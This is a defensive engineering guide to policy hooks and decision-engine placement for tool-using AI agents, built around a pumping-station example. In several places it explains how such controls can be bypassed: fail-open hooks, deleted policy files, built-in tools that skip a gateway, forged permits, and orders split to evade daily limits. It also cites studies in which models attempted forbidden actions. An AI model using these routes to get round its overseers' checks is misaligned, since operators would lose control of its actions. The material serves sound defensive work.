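| Field | Source the hook accepts | What the hook disregards |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Its own configuration | Any name in the model's text |
| Action | The function about to run | The model's description of it |
| Part | The argument, if it matches a catalogue entry | Free text about the part |
| Price | The stored catalogue | "18" |
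| Approval | A message on the operator's authenticated channel | "operator" |
| Purpose | The task the operator assigned | "emergency repair" |

The part number does have to come from the model, because choosing the part is the model's job. The hook can only check that the part exists and that the rules allow it.

Tool results need similar care because some, such as the supplier's reply, contain text from strangers. RAC accepts a resource only if the original grant covers it or the monitor can trace it to the verified output of an earlier approved step. In one example, a user lets an assistant look for free slots in a calendar, and the assistant then tries to search an email thread mentioned in a generated note. The thread exists, but the grant doesn't cover it and the monitor can't trace it to verified output, so RAC blocks the search.

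RAC let through none of 1,008 violating workflows in a constructed test, while a simpler check of allowed tools and previously used resources missed 509. The test cases came from the same definitions as RAC's rules, so the perfect score mainly shows that the code follows those definitions. On plans that a language model wrote without seeing the rules, RAC stopped 207 of the 223 violations it reached.

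Some facts are hard to establish without a model, such as whether an argument originated in untrusted text. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets a model supply such facts, but only by picking from a fixed list of values, and ordinary code then makes the decision. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, this cut the attackers' success rate from between 3 and 7 percent to zero with four models. Completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 88 to 76 percent with DeepSeek-v4-pro. The pumping station can avoid this trade-off because every fact in its five rules can come from a device, a file or the operators.

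### One rule, two runtimes

The second step, normalization, looks like clerical work, but it can defeat a sound rule. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, tested a local hook that applies one policy format to both Claude Code and Codex and keeps signed evidence of its decisions. The first test used nine kinds of hand-built tool call in each runtime's format, or 18 cases. All 18 matched expectation. However, Zhou had derived the expectations from the source code, so a match means that the software behaved as its code implied, and some of that behaviour was unsafe. Three kinds of call came out differently on the two runtimes:

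| Hand-built call | Claude Code format | Codex format |
|---|---|---|
| Write to a file in `secrets/`, which a rule forbids | Blocked | Allowed |
| Destructive `rm -rf` command, given as a list of arguments | Allowed | Blocked |
| Event label that contradicts the phase | Allowed | Rejected |

Claude Code's `Write` tool puts the file path in its own field. Codex's `apply_patch` sends the whole edit as one block of text with the path somewhere inside, so the path rule had no field to compare and didn't match. CATP allows any call that no rule matches. An implementer therefore has to extract the path in the adapter or deny every file edit whose path the adapter can't find. Cedar denies unmatched requests by default, which removes part of this danger, but a missing field can still stop a `forbid` rule from applying, as happened with the first version of R4.

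CATP also stays inactive when it finds no policy, which is convenient for a developer who hasn't written one yet. At the station, though, deleting the policy file would turn off enforcement, so the station's hook should deny tool calls when the policy is missing.

In the `rm -rf` case, the rule searched for a pattern in a string. The Codex adapter joined the list into a string, but the Claude Code adapter left it as a list, which the rule couldn't search. This gap doesn't cause failures in practice because Claude Code sends strings, but an adapter should still reject input types it doesn't support.

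Joining a list of arguments with spaces can make different commands look identical. Zhou gave the Codex adapter two argument lists for `printf`, a command that prints text. One ended in the single argument `a b` and the other in two arguments, `a` and `b`. Run directly, the commands print `a b` and `ab`. After the adapter joined each list, the two actions were identical, so no policy could have allowed one and denied the other. With a delete command, deleting one file called `old data` could look the same as deleting two files called `old` and `data`. Zhou used synthetic inputs and did not show that a current version of Codex could produce them. An adapter should preserve the structure of the arguments, and one way to test this is to rebuild the call from the normalized request and compare it with the original.

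Zhou then ran the real programs, with a script instead of the model choosing the calls. The eight runs covered a shell command and a file write, each allowed once and denied once on both runtimes. The hook fired every time, and the target file was absent after all four denials. This is good evidence that the two runtimes block denied calls on the routes tested, but it doesn't show whether they do so on other routes.

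In the live runs, Codex reported its file edits under the tool name `Bash` because it had routed them through its shell tool, although OpenAI's *Hooks* gives the name as `apply_patch`. So a developer should capture real events from the installed version before writing rules about tool names. When Zhou put a logging script between the hook and Codex, the script held back the hook's output until the hook had exited, and Codex missed the denial.

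### Hooks that fail open

Late output is one of several hook failures that can let a call through. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code hook blocks a call by exiting with code 2. The call normally proceeds if the hook exits with code 1, the usual Unix code for failure, or if its script crashes, times out or is missing from the configured path. An operator can make command and HTTP hooks block the call in these cases by setting `onFailure` to `block`. A mistake in the name filter is harder to notice. For example, `mcp__memory` matches none of the tools on a server called "memory", though it looks as if it covers them all, so the hook never fires.

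Codex hooks can also fail to stop a tool call. According to OpenAI, Codex doesn't support "ask" as an answer yet, so it treats a hook that returns "ask" as failed and lets the tool call continue. Codex skips a new or changed hook until someone has reviewed it, unless an administrator installed it as a managed hook. An update to an ordinary hook on an unattended machine could therefore disable the check until someone visits to review it.

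The agent works normally in all of these cases, and only a call that should have failed reveals the fault. The station's developers can avoid most of them by making denial the path that every error leads to:

```python
def run_tool(call):
    try:
        request = normalize(call)      # fails on missing or unexpected fields
        add_trusted_facts(request)     # lockout switch, catalogue price, budget
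        answer = engine.evaluate(request)
        allowed = answer.allow and not answer.errors
    except Exception:
        allowed, answer = False, None
    if not allowed:
        return denial(answer)
    return TOOLS[request.tool](**request.arguments)
```

### What changes between the check and the action

The last line of that function calls the tool directly with the arguments from the request that the engine evaluated. Many agents instead pass a string to a shell, and other programs may alter it on the way. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, collected 47,828 shell calls that six developers' coding agents had made on Windows, and replayed them through probes that report what each program received without executing anything. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12 percent of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When the change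 affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 81 percent of cases.

The usual cause is that a second program parses the text. `console.log("test")` can arrive as `console.log(test)`, without its quotation marks, and one Windows shell cuts off long arguments. A policy could then approve one command while the computer runs another. Yang and colleagues built a tool that sends the call through a channel the intermediate program doesn't parse, such as a file, and refuses any call it can't deliver intact. They compare calls using the receiving program's parser, because comparing them as strings flagged 15 of 35 unchanged pairs as changed. The station's tools avoid the problem by taking typed values and using no shell.

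Claude Code and Codex both let hooks rewrite a tool call's arguments, and both run matching hooks in parallel. If another hook rewrites a call, the policy hook will have checked the old version. The policy check should therefore run after all rewrites.

Even if the call stays the same, the conditions it depends on may change before it runs. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw when the program acts as if the conditions it checked still held. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 multi-step agent tasks and found 56 in which an earlier call read something that a later call assumed was unchanged. Merging such a pair of calls into one operation shortened the average gap between check and use from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Their automatic detector found at most a quarter of the vulnerable sequences, so developers can't rely on it to find the pairs.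 The same flaw can arise within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes web pages that change after a browser agent picks a target but before it clicks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only two papers on these flaws.

The gap is much longer at the pumping station, where a single model query can take 22 seconds. A technician might lock valve 2 after the agent reads that it is free but before the agent proposes to move it. The hook must therefore read the lockout switch immediately before the decision and never reuse a reading from the conversation. The technician could still lock the valve in the fraction of a second between that check and the motor starting. Their safety shouldn't depend on the software's timing, so the switch should also cut the motor's power.

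Parallel tool calls can also create a race condition in the budget check. If 3,000 euros remain, two simultaneous orders of 2,000 euros can both pass. The hook should handle orders one at a time and deduct the price before each order goes out, much as *Agenra* counts an attempt before the tool runs.

### Denials the agent can plan around

A denied agent still has a task to finish, and what it does next depends on what it learns from the denial. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that act in the physical world, gives every tool result the same form: a success flag, a value if the call succeeded and a reason if it failed. A blocked call comes back in that form too, so the model can recover by combining its tools differently, with no special routine. *A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw* adds hints about conditions under which the action might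 be allowed. For the locked valve, the station's hook could return:

```json
{
  "success": false,
  "reason": "policy_denied",
  "detail": "A technician has locked out valve 2.",
  "hint": "Report the pressure and continue with other work."
}
```

The label `policy_denied` separates this result from a motor fault, which might justify a retry. An agent that mistakes a denial for a fault and tries 100 times would spend 37 minutes on model queries alone. The hook can also end the task after, say, three identical denials.

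Hints need some thought, because the model will act on them. If a rule limits single orders to 500 euros and the denial mentions the limit, the agent may split an 800-euro order in two. That might be what the operators want, but if it defeats the purpose of the rule, they also need a limit on the daily total.

### A common contract for hooks

Each runtime has its own event names, input fields and failure behaviour, so an operator with two runtimes has to build and test two hooks. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (2026), still in beta, is meant to standardize these hooks. Its configuration file, called the manifest, specifies where in the agent loop to check, which policy to run and which part of the call to evaluate. The specification defines eight interception points: agent startup and shutdown, user input and final output, and before and after each model call and each tool call.

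At each interception point, the program hosting the agent supplies a snapshot of its state. The specification's software turns this into a standard input containing the interception point, the item being judged, the snapshot, details of the tool, and annotations from any classifiers or other services the operator configured. It then runs the policy engine and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate. If the software can't process the policy, the evidence or the verdict, it fails closed. In Microsoft's example, one manifest and one Rego policy stop an email agent from writing to outside recipients, and a Python program and a Node program get the same verdict.

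A shared contract would remove much of the confusion over exit codes and unsupported answers. It would probably not have fixed the `secrets/` case, because the host still builds the snapshot. If the host passes on a patch without extracting the path, the policy can't check the path. As with Cedar, the host also has to supply any counters. An offline device can't use annotations from a remote service. During an outage, no one is available to handle an "escalate" verdict, so the station should hold the call and treat the verdict as a denial.

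### Listing every route to an effect

A hook can check only the calls that reach it. OpenAI describes Codex's pre-call hook as "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do equivalent work through another tool. The hook intercepts simple shell calls but not all of the newer streaming ones, and it doesn't intercept web searches. In Claude Code, a hook on the `Skill` tool fires when the model invokes a skill (a packaged set of instructions), but not when a user types the skill's name. Anthropic provides a different event for that case. Enforcement at a lower layer can cover some of these gaps. For example, OpenAI says Codex's network rules also apply to scripts and subprocesses that a command starts.

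To find the gaps, an implementer can start from effects instead of tools. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), a design for always-on agents, offers a useful model. It names ten hooks, five that track where information came from and five that decide, and denies any kind of action missing from its list. A reviewer can then compare the program with a finite list. For the station, the procedure would be:

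1. List the effects that matter, such as a valve moving or money leaving the budget.
2. For each effect, search the code and the machine for every route to it, including retry routines, scheduled jobs and other programs.
3. Name the hook or host restriction that covers each route. Remove any route that has neither.
4. Make the hook deny every tool and action that isn't on the list.
5. Attempt one forbidden action by each route, and check the valve or the file itself as well as the hook's answer.
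6. Repeat the exercise whenever the runtime, a tool or a plugin changes.

| Effect | Route | What covers it |
|---|---|---|
| A valve moves | `adjust_valve` | Hook, with R2 and R4 |
| A valve moves | Retry after a motor fault | The retry calls `run_tool`, so the hook checks it again |
| A valve moves | Another program writes to the motor controller | Operating-system permissions |
| Money leaves the budget | `order_part` | Hook, with R3 and R5 |
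| Money leaves the budget | Program resends an order after a lost connection | Hook, plus an order number that lets the supplier reject duplicates |
| Data leaves the station | `write_report` | Hook, with a fixed destination |
| Data leaves the station | Any program opens a connection | Firewall with a short list of addresses |
| The policy or a counter changes | `write_report` with a path outside the report folder | Fixed folder, and files the agent's account can't write |

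## Choosing where the decision engine runs

The last row of that table relies on the operating system to stop the agent from writing to the policy file. But file permissions apply to whole accounts, and they don't stop a program from changing other code in its own process. The protection therefore depends on where the decision engine runs. Its location determines who can change the policy, bypass the hook, copy the keys or stop the engine, although the engine returns the same answer to the same request in every location.

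The hardest case is an agent that can run shell commands or edit files, as coding agents do. Such an agent can do anything its account can do. The pumping-station agent has neither ability, but a flaw in one of its tools could give it a similar one.

### Five placements compared

The table below assumes that the agent has a shell and runs under an ordinary account. The signing keys are the private keys the station uses to sign its decision log or the permits that a tool checks before it acts.

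| Placement | Who could alter the policy | Who could skip the hook | Who could read the signing keys | Who could crash the engine | Works offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library in the agent's process | Agent, in memory if not on disk | Agent | Agent | Agent, or a bug anywhere in the program | Yes |
| WebAssembly module in the agent's process | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent, though a bug in the engine stays inside the module | Yes |
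| Separate process under another account | Machine's administrator | Agent, if its own account can still operate the tools | Machine's administrator | Administrator, or an agent that uses up the memory | Yes |
| Gateway on another machine | Gateway's administrator | Agent, if it holds credentials for the tools | Gateway's administrator | Gateway's administrator, or anyone who can flood it with requests | Only if the gateway is on site |
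| Hardware-protected enclave, separate from the agent | Whoever supplies the enclave's policy | Agent, if it can reach the tools directly | Nobody, unless the hardware or the enclave's code has a flaw | Machine's administrator, by refusing to run it | Yes, but remote checks of its code have to wait |

Moving the engine away from the agent protects the policy and the keys, but it doesn't force the agent to use the hook. If the agent's account can still drive the valve motor, or if the agent holds the supplier's password, the agent can act without a decision from the engine. The tools and their credentials therefore have to be separated from the agent too.

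Developers disagree about how separate the decision engine should be from the agent. AWS argues for an enforcement layer "that sits outside the agent and tools." *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) goes further and treats the agent's whole machine as untrusted. But *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) argues that a local engine keeps the same guarantees as a central one. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit normally evaluates policies in the agent's own process. Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the agent can do on its machine.

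### Engines in the agent's process

The simplest engine is a library that the hook calls as a function. The Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of packages, includes such an engine. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* explains that the toolkit attaches to the extension points of existing agent frameworks, such as LangChain's callbacks, so a developer can add it without rewriting the agent. It accepts rules in Cedar, Rego or YAML, a common configuration format.

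Microsoft compares the engine to an operating system kernel, and every call does pass through the engine before it runs. But the processor stops ordinary programs from writing to a real kernel's memory, and nothing comparable separates two pieces of Python code in one process. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware, without the isolation of a kernel or of hardware, and recommends adding containers and network restrictions underneath.

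An agent with a shell could start a new program that never loads the toolkit. It might also bypass the policies by deleting their files, because the engine allows every action when it has loaded no policies. The engine does deny a call when evaluation produces an error. The pumping station would need the toolkit's strict mode, which denies by default, but an agent that can edit the program's configuration could probably turn that mode off.

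Faramesh converts each proposed call to a standard form and returns permit, defer or deny. In its local mode, the engine runs on the agent's machine, usually in the same process. Fatmi calls local mode "a deployment optimization, not a semantic downgrade." This is true of the engine's answers, because they depend only on the call, the policy and the stored state. But Fatmi also promises that no action can bypass the engine, and whether that holds depends on the machine it runs on. Fatmi accepts that the library version "assumes host integrity", and an agent with shell access under the same account breaks that assumption.

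Faramesh has a partial remedy. When the engine allows a call, it signs a permit that contains a cryptographic digest of that exact call. The code that runs the tool rejects any call without a valid permit. In Fatmi's tests, 10,000 direct calls to a tool and 10,000 attempts to reuse an old permit for a different call all failed. But by Fatmi's overall measure, 0.07 percent of attempts in normal operation still ran without a valid permit, which Fatmi attributes to injected faults and deliberately malformed requests. The tests also don't cover an agent that can read the engine's signing key and sign its own permits, which could happen if the agent and the engine share an account.

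An agent with a few fixed tools, none of which runs code, can't attack the engine in these ways. Fatmi's claim holds for such an agent until someone finds a flaw in one of its tools.

### What WebAssembly confines

WebAssembly is a program format that another program, the host, loads and runs in a sandbox. A WebAssembly module has its own block of memory and can call only the outside functions that the host gives it. A bug in a decision engine running in a module therefore can't overwrite the agent's memory or open files that the host hasn't offered. If the engine crashes, the host receives an error and can deny the agent's request.

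This protects the host from the module but does not protect the module. The host loads the module, supplies its inputs, receives its answer, and can read and change its memory.

The authorization company Cerbos sells an engine of this kind. According to its *Embedded Policy Decision Points*, a JavaScript host program gives the engine a WebAssembly file and a source for its policy bundle, then calls a function such as `isAllowed` with the user's identity and roles, the resource's attributes and the action. If the rules use a signed login token, the host also supplies the function that verifies the token. An attacker who controls the host could therefore load a different policy, claim a different role, accept a forged token or ignore a denial.

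Cerbos intends the engine for places such as browsers and mobile apps, where it can keep working offline with the last bundle it downloaded. A browser might use it to decide whether to show a "Delete" button. A wrong decision there does little harm if a server checks the user's permission again before deleting anything. The disconnected pumping station has no server to repeat the check, so its local decision is final.

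Anyone who holds the bundle can also study it. Cerbos warns that a bundle reveals which resources and actions exist, who may use them and under what conditions, and which attributes affect the decision. An attacker could use this information to find edge cases. The station's bundle, for example, would show that R5 limits orders by the day, so an agent could place three orders just before midnight and three more just after.

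Cerbos lets an operator filter a bundle by resource, action, role and other properties before a client downloads it. The station's operators should likewise leave out rules for the other two stations. They can't hide the remaining rules from an agent that shares a process with the engine, so those rules have to be safe for the agent to know.

WebAssembly would protect the policy if the operator instead ran the engine in the host and the agent's code in the module. This could suit an agent that writes small programs as part of its work, but the station's agent doesn't need to run its own code.

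### Moving the engine to another machine

AWS's version of an outside layer is AgentCore Gateway, a service between an agent and its remote tools. When an operator attaches a policy to the gateway, the gateway blocks every call the policy doesn't allow. It also sends the agent a tool list that omits any tool the policy would always deny, so the model doesn't propose calls to it.

AWS gives two reasons for this design. The model can't enforce its own limits, and hard-coded checks in agents and tools become difficult to audit when there are many of them. An embedded engine with a separate policy file also largely addresses both concerns, because it keeps the rules outside the model and in one place. Unlike an embedded engine, the gateway runs apart from the agent's machine, but AWS notes that it enforces policy only on traffic routed through it. An agent with a shell and its own credentials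 for a tool could bypass the gateway by calling the tool directly.

Kodathala makes a stronger argument for separating the decision engine from the agent, saying that "a permission system that lives inside the compromised process is compromised along with it." His gateway, aiAuthZ, keeps the policy, the users' keys and other secrets on a machine the agent has no credentials for. An agent with a shell could then change anything on its own machine without affecting the policy.

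The agent could still bypass the gateway. When Kodathala tested two agent programs that kept their built-in shell, file and web tools alongside the gateway, the model carried out the sensitive action with a built-in tool and never called the gateway. By default, aiAuthZ only returns an allow or deny decision and the agent's machine runs the tool, so the agent can still access the enforcement hook.

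Kodathala proposes three remedies, in increasing order of strength:

1. A program checks the agent's configuration and reports any built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's.
2. The agent runs on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway.
3. The gateway keeps all credentials and adds them to a call only after approving it.

With the third remedy, an agent gains little by bypassing the gateway, because the outside service rejects calls without credentials. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, also keep the service's credential behind their gateway.

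Neither project's results show that a remote engine is safer than a local one. Kodathala ran eight attack scenarios against 15 models. The models' worst-case rates of attempting the forbidden action ranged from 0 to 75 percent, but no attack succeeded with the gateway in place. The policy denied the tools that the attacks needed, and a local engine enforcing the same policy would have denied them too. Kodathala names a direct comparison with in-process defences as the next step.

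Millstone and colleagues compared agents that had rules only in their prompts with agents that also had the gateway. Across 3,621 trials, forbidden outcomes fell from 57.6 percent to 0.2 percent with the gateway, which is strong evidence for enforcing rules outside the model. But the study assumed the agent could not bypass the gateway, and the placements differ on that point. The case for separation therefore rests mainly on who can change what, along with Kodathala's observation about built-in tools.

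### Enclaves and their limits

A hardware-protected enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer whose memory the processor hides from the operating system. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, explains that an enclave can provide remote attestation, a cryptographic proof to a distant verifier that the enclave is running specific, unmodified code. The station's operators could use that proof to decide whether to send the enclave a signing key.

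An enclave protects only what is inside it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of this technology, warns that the boundary around one component doesn't automatically cover an agent's memory, tools or connections. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) explain that putting the agent and the engine together in one protected virtual machine isn't enough either, because the hardware keeps out the computer's owner but doesn't stop the agent from attacking the engine.

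Airlock uses two protected virtual machines. One runs the agent, and the other holds the policy, credentials and log, and handles all the agent's network and file access. The agent receives fake credentials, which the second machine replaces with real ones in approved requests. Even an agent that took over its own operating system could not change the policy, provided the firmware and the second machine were sound. On 12 agent tasks, the design increased average completion time by 7 percent.

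That would be attractive for an agent with a shell, but it fits the pumping station poorly. Abdollahi and colleagues built their design for an Arm processor feature that no commercial chip offered at the time, so they emulated the feature on a small development board. They also leave physical attacks out of scope, though an enclave at an unattended site would ideally resist them. The computer's owner can still refuse to run the protected machines.

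Some of the protection also depends on a network connection. Airlock's log service holds each new encrypted web connection until a cloud ledger confirms the record. If the operators' server released keys only after a fresh attestation, a restart during an outage would leave the station's enclave without its keys. The stored files also need protection, because otherwise someone could restore yesterday's copy of the disk and return the order count to yesterday's value.

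### Rebuilding the separation on site

A remote gateway can't return decisions while the link is down, and Fatmi's rule is then to deny or postpone every call, even a harmless sensor reading. The operators need a backup engine at the station that is separate from the agent, as the gateway is. Running the backup in the agent's process would make the policy easiest to change during an outage, when nobody outside could notice.

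The easiest way to separate the engine from the agent is to use a second account on the same computer. The agent runs under one account, and the engine, the credentials and the tools run under the other. Sharing one account would expose the credentials to other programs. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), an analysis of agents as operating systems, reports that every program an agent starts inherits the agent's credentials, and that any other process under the same account can read them.

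Abdollahi and colleagues describe a similar division in OpenShell, the Nvidia agent runtime on which Airlock builds. OpenShell runs the agent in a sandbox and a supervisor in a separate container. The supervisor checks each connection against the policy, adds the credentials and opens the real connection. The sandbox's only network path is to the supervisor. Microsoft also says its toolkit's engine can run in a separate container beside the agent. But moving the engine alone would not protect R5 if the agent's process still supplied the order count.

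As a backup to the hook, the operating system can restrict any program an approved tool starts. *ActPlane* (2026) cautions that these restrictions control access to files and networks rather than actions like ordering a part, and that their error messages can confuse an agent. *Grimlock* (2026) uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small checking programs inside the kernel, to force an agent's network traffic through a guard without changing the agent's code.

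Two accounts on one computer still share a kernel, and a flaw in it could let the agent get into the other account. Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases in which agents escaped from containers and virtual machines through configuration mistakes and software bugs. Adding a second, small computer removes the shared kernel. It would hold the policy, the credentials and the connections to the valves and the supplier, and the agent's computer would reach it by a local cable. This is a smaller version of aiAuthZ's arrangement. The operators would have to buy, power and update another device, and if it failed, the agent could not do anything.

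The operators could also have the valve controller enforce some of the limits. It could refuse to open any valve beyond 60 percent and accept commands only with a credential held by the engine's account. Then an agent that took over everything else on its own account still could not open a valve fully. A controller can't sensibly manage a parts budget, though, so this works best in addition to the decision engine. Microsoft likewise says that its toolkit provides no physical safety interlocks and advises combining it with a dedicated robot-safety system.

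### A placement for the pumping station

The station should run the engine in a separate process under a second account, and let the valve controller enforce the 60 percent limit as well. The process under the second account, which I'll call the guard, contains the hook and the tools as well as the engine:

```
agent account                     guard account
model and agent loop  -- call --> hook -> engine -> tool -> valve or supplier
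                      <- result -
```

The developers would move the earlier `run_tool` function into the guard, and the agent's program would send each call to it through a local socket, a channel between processes on one machine. Linux can report which account opened the socket, so the agent doesn't need a password that it might leak. The extra message costs little, since a short exchange between two processes took about 35 microseconds on Abdollahi and colleagues' board. The accounts would have these rights:

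| Account | What it runs | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The model and the agent loop | Its working folder and the guard's socket |
| Guard | The hook, the engine and the four tools | The sensors, valve controller, supplier, counters and keys; the policy, but only to read it |
| Administrator | Installation and repairs | Everything |

The model runs locally, so the agent's account needs no network access and a firewall rule can block all of its traffic. An attacker who gained a shell through the agent could not directly operate a valve or pay a supplier, and could not edit the policy or read the keys. The attacker could still ask the guard for anything the policy allows, including three orders a day.

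A crash of the guard would also be safe for the valves and the budget. The agent can operate the tools only through the guard, so new actions stop until the operating system restarts the guard. With an in-process engine, the programmer has to make sure that every error leads to a denial. The developers should also limit the agent account's memory, because a 3-billion-parameter model uses much of a small computer's memory, and Linux may kill the guard to free some when memory runs out.

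Moving the tools into the guard creates a new risk because a flawed tool now runs with the guard's rights. If `write_report` let the model choose the path, the agent could overwrite the order count, a file its own account can't modify. The guard should choose the file name and treat the report as plain text. Making the policy read-only for the guard further limits the damage a flawed tool could do.

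A library in the agent's process would be easier to build and would probably stop most of the bad calls this agent could propose. Running the engine under a second account is worth the extra work because it needs no new hardware, keeps working during an outage and still protects the policy if one of the agent's own components has a flaw. A second computer would be the better choice if the operators ever gave the agent a shell, since an agent that can run arbitrary programs has many more chances to find a flaw in the shared kernel. None of these placements would stop an intruder who could open the cabinet and replace the disk.

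## Measuring what a local decision costs

The guard adds work to every tool call, and the agent waits while the guard does it. Up to six things take time:

1. starting a process, if the hook launches a new program for each call
2. loading the policy and checking its signature
3. gathering facts, such as a catalogue price or the position of a lockout switch
4. evaluating the rules
5. writing the decision log to disk
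6. crossing a network, if part of the check runs on another machine

Published times for a permission check range from nanoseconds to seconds, partly because authors timed different items on this list.

### Where the time goes

Evaluating the rules usually takes less than a millisecond. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) turns a policy into a small C program that answers in at most 17 nanoseconds. It also quotes older medians of 4 to 11 microseconds (millionths of a second) for Cedar and 76 to 676 for Rego. Extra rules add little time. In Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026), the median rose from 5 microseconds with one rule to 19 with 100, and the station has five. A rule that calls a heavier program can take much longer. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a plugin that looks for personal data in text added 2.4 seconds on average.

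Gathering facts often takes longer than applying rules to them. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) puts its decision logic at under a microsecond, but estimates that reading stored state takes 0.1 to 1 ms from Redis, an in-memory database, and 1 to 5 ms from PostgreSQL, a conventional one. In *Securing the Agent* (2026), applying the rules took less than 1 ms, a data lookup about 5 ms and the trip to an authentication server about 14 ms. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) is one exception, attributing 6.8 ms of its 12.4 ms median latency to Open Policy Agent's evaluation and 2.1 ms to fetching context.

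Disk writes delay each call because the guard must record its decision before it permits the call. The record survives a power cut only if the guard waits for the operating system to force it from memory to disk, an operation called fsync. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, measured a median of 4.0 ms for a request that did nothing, most of it spent on one forced log write. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, without a file lock and forced writes, two programs writing to one log at the same time lost almost 10 percent of the records, and eight lost 31 percent. Adding both safeguards stopped the losses but made each write take about 4.5 times as long.

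Starting a process can take longer than all the other steps combined. Zhou's command-line hook took 142 to 145 ms to start and return when it found no policy. Loading a policy should be much quicker. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis verified the signature and digests of a package of 950 text passages in 4.4 ms on a Raspberry Pi 5, and that package is far larger than the station's policy.

### Figures that cannot be ranked

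Microsoft advertises that its policy engine takes less than 0.1 ms at the 99th percentile, the time within which 99 percent of calls finish. Its benchmark supports this only for checking the rules alone, which took 0.03 ms. With trust scores, privilege checks and an audit log, the 99th percentile was 0.42 ms. The audit log accounted for 68 percent of the median time, even though the test did not use a disk.

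Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a gateway that scans the arguments of each tool call for signs of attack before it applies the policy. They report a median of 8.3 ms over 1,000 calls. Put beside the other systems, the figures look like a league table:

| System | Median | What the time includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, rules only | 0.009 ms | Rules, in a program already running | Process start, disk, network |
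| Microsoft, everything on | 0.07 ms | Rules, trust score, privilege check, audit log in memory | Process start, disk, network |
| Yuan and colleagues | 8.3 ms | Reading the arguments, a local web request, scanning, rules | Any trip to another machine |
| *Before the Tool Call*, cloud | 53 ms | Lookup, rules, signing, handling the web request | The client's network trip, and a 9 ms log write made afterwards |
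| Zhou | 85 ms | Loading the policy, rules, records forced to disk | Process start of 142 to 145 ms |
| *Before the Tool Call*, local | 174 ms | Starting a Python process, rules | Network |

Such a ranking would be misleading for the two rows from *Before the Tool Call*, because they measure different things. The local version took 174 ms per decision, but it started a new Python process each time, and an engine that stayed running would avoid most of that delay. The cloud version took 53 ms, about a third as long, but that figure excludes the network delay between the client and the server.

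Kodathala similarly compares aiAuthZ's decision time of 0.006 to 0.030 ms with the 53 ms another system takes for a cloud lookup. The aiAuthZ figure includes a policy evaluation and two database writes on the gateway, but not the time the agent's request takes to reach the gateway.

Zhou's 85 ms can't be divided among its parts either, because Zhou timed them together and never switched them off one at a time. The figure is the median difference between paired runs of the same program with and without a policy. The run with a policy also loads and evaluates the policy, saves a copy of the action, and adds an entry to the log, with forced writes for both the copy and the entry.

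The saved copy needs two forced disk writes and the log entry needs a third. If each took 4 ms, the time Commey measured for a whole request, the three would take 12 ms and leave most of the 85 ms unexplained. The two measurements come from different machines and software, so disk writes could still be the cause. Because the cause is uncertain, nobody can use the 85 ms as an estimate of how long it takes to write a durable log or evaluate a policy.

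### What a microbenchmark leaves out

A microbenchmark runs one small operation many thousands of times in a program that is already loaded. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) repeated each operation 100,000 times in each of three runs. Authorizing a request took 0.468 microseconds on average, and checking that an approval was still current took 0.080 microseconds.

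At that speed, a day of decisions at the pumping station would take less than a millisecond, less time than one of Commey's requests. Shajari's test excluded disk access, persistent audit logging, databases, networks and the model. The second operation only compared two stored numbers, and Shajari warns that its time is close to the clock's measurement noise. The benchmark also used a preliminary security-operations configuration, while the paper's main experiments concern a trading agent.

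Shajari states all of these limits. The test shows that the decision logic isn't the bottleneck, and repeating it after a code change would show whether the logic had become slower, but it can't predict how long the station's agent will wait.

### The pumping station's budget

At 85 ms each, 2,000 checks take 170 seconds a day. The station's model needs about 22 seconds per query, so the check adds about 0.4 percent to that time. If the hook also launched Zhou's command-line program for every call, the total would be about 230 ms per call, or roughly 1 percent. The guard stays running, so it avoids that extra time.

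Zhou used an Intel i9 computer, and a Raspberry Pi may well be slower. If the check took ten times as long on the Pi, it would add 28 minutes to about 12 hours of model time, and the station could still finish its day's work.

These percentages depend on the workload as much as on the check. With the same 32 rules, *ActPlane* added 1.9 percent overhead to a replay of an agent's actions and 6.5 percent to compiling the Linux kernel. The replay's percentage was lower because the agent spent much of its time waiting for the model.

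For a slow agent, wrong denials add more delay than slow checks. In *Sapien* (2026), which tested agents with larger models, every blocked action led to another model query, which took between 4 and 11 seconds on average. At the station, one extra query takes as long as 259 checks. Yuan and colleagues' gateway wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, the station would have 24 needless denials a day, and the extra queries would take about 530 seconds, three times as long as all the checks. The developers would gain more from correcting a faulty rule than from a faster engine.

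### When 85 milliseconds is too long

Suppose the operators want the station to hold a steady pressure by correcting valve 2 every 20 ms. The model is far too slow to choose each correction, so it would set a target pressure and ordinary control code would move the valve. The operators still want the policy to cover every movement, but each check takes 85 ms, so four more corrections would fall due before the guard had approved the first.

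Most of the work can move out of the loop, but some of the moves weaken the check:

| What moves | How | What the station loses |
|---|---|---|
| Process start | The guard stays running | Very little, if the operating system restarts it after a crash |
| Policy loading | The guard loads the policy once | A new policy has no effect until the guard reloads |
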